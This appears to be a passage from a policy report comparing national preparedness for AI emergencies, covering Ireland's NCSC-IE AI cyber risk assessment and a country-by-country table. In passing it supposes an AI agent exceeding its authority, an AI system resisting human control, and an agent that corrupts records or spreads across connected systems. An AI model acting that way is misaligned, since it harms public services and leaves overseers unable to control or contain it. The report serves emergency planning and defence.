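Another article in The Strategist defines an AI crisis as a threat to public safety or national security that involves an advanced AI system. A future Australian assessment could start from this definition. The article's examples are misuse, loss of human control and unforeseen incidents, such as a weakness in a widely used agent or an unexpected interaction that spreads across connected systems. Including unforeseen incidents is valuable because it covers accidents that involve neither a criminal nor an AI system resisting human control. However, the definition is too broad for a single entry because it would cover any large cyber attack in which the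 attackers used advanced AI.

### Ireland

Ireland's cyber security agency, NCSC-IE, identified AI as a systemic risk in its National Cyber Risk Assessment. It followed up with the *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which looks at AI from the point of view of the organisations that use it and advises public bodies. The agency surveyed and interviewed public organisations, then wrote risk scenarios for each stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement.

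This assessment covers cyber risk in public services, so it does not count as an Irish entry for an AI emergency. Its scenarios are meant to help managers secure the systems they buy, rather than to help the country cope if those systems fail everywhere at once.

Even so, NCSC-IE collected the kind of information that emergency planners in other countries lack. It found that few public bodies had monitoring designed for AI and that many struggled to find staff who could manage its security risks. In half of the organisations that responded, only some employees had access to cloud-based AI tools. The agency thought this was sensible caution in some cases, but warned that in others staff might be using AI without permission.

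That would matter a lot in an emergency. Suppose the government learned that a particular AI agent was corrupting records and asked every public body whether it used the agent. Some would wrongly say no because their managers didn't know it was in use. Responders would then have to search networks for unreported uses of the agent, which could take a long time with little monitoring.

The agency also noted that AI agents often have high-level access and connections to databases, so an agent under an attacker's control could move from one system to another and cause widespread disruption. Many of the organisations were considering adopting agents soon. The agency was mainly concerned about attackers and poor set-up, but its advice would also limit the damage from an agent that exceeded its authority on its own, because an agent with access to fewer databases can do less harm, whatever the reason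 it goes wrong.

Ireland's approach takes fewer resources than writing a national scenario, and it produces facts that officials can check. It also leaves the largest risks for somebody else to manage. One department can secure its own AI system, but it can't find out how many others rely on the same supplier or decide which of them should disconnect first.

### The same tests in each place

The table includes the UK for comparison. "Not established" means the question is still open, and a country with that entry may well have unpublished plans, or published plans under another name.

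| Place | Status of AI | Scenario | Owner | Response plan | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Chronic risk since January 2025; no published acute entry | Loss-of-control scenarios in an unpublished AI register | None named publicly | In preparation in October 2026 | None announced |
| China | Subject for monitoring in the national plan since February 2025 | Loss of control described since September 2024 | None named for AI; CAC co-ordinates cyber emergencies | Guidelines for AI service providers, September 2025 | Not established |
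| United States | One of six hazards in a 2024 catastrophic-risk assessment; place in the national register not established | AI's effect on several global catastrophes, and human disempowerment | Not established | Not established | CISA exercise on an AI incident, 2024 |
| European Union | Loss of control named in the July 2025 code for developers; place in any EU-wide list of emergencies not established | Not established | Developers must manage risks from their own models; emergency lead not established | Company safety frameworks and reporting deadlines | Not established |
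| Australia | No national risk assessment in September 2025 | Written by outside researchers | Nobody for general-purpose AI in September 2025, according to those researchers | Not established | Not established |
| Ireland | Systemic risk in the National Cyber Risk Assessment | Cyber risks to public bodies' AI systems | Not established | Security advice for public bodies; national plan not established | Not established |
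| Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Switzerland and the Nordic countries | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
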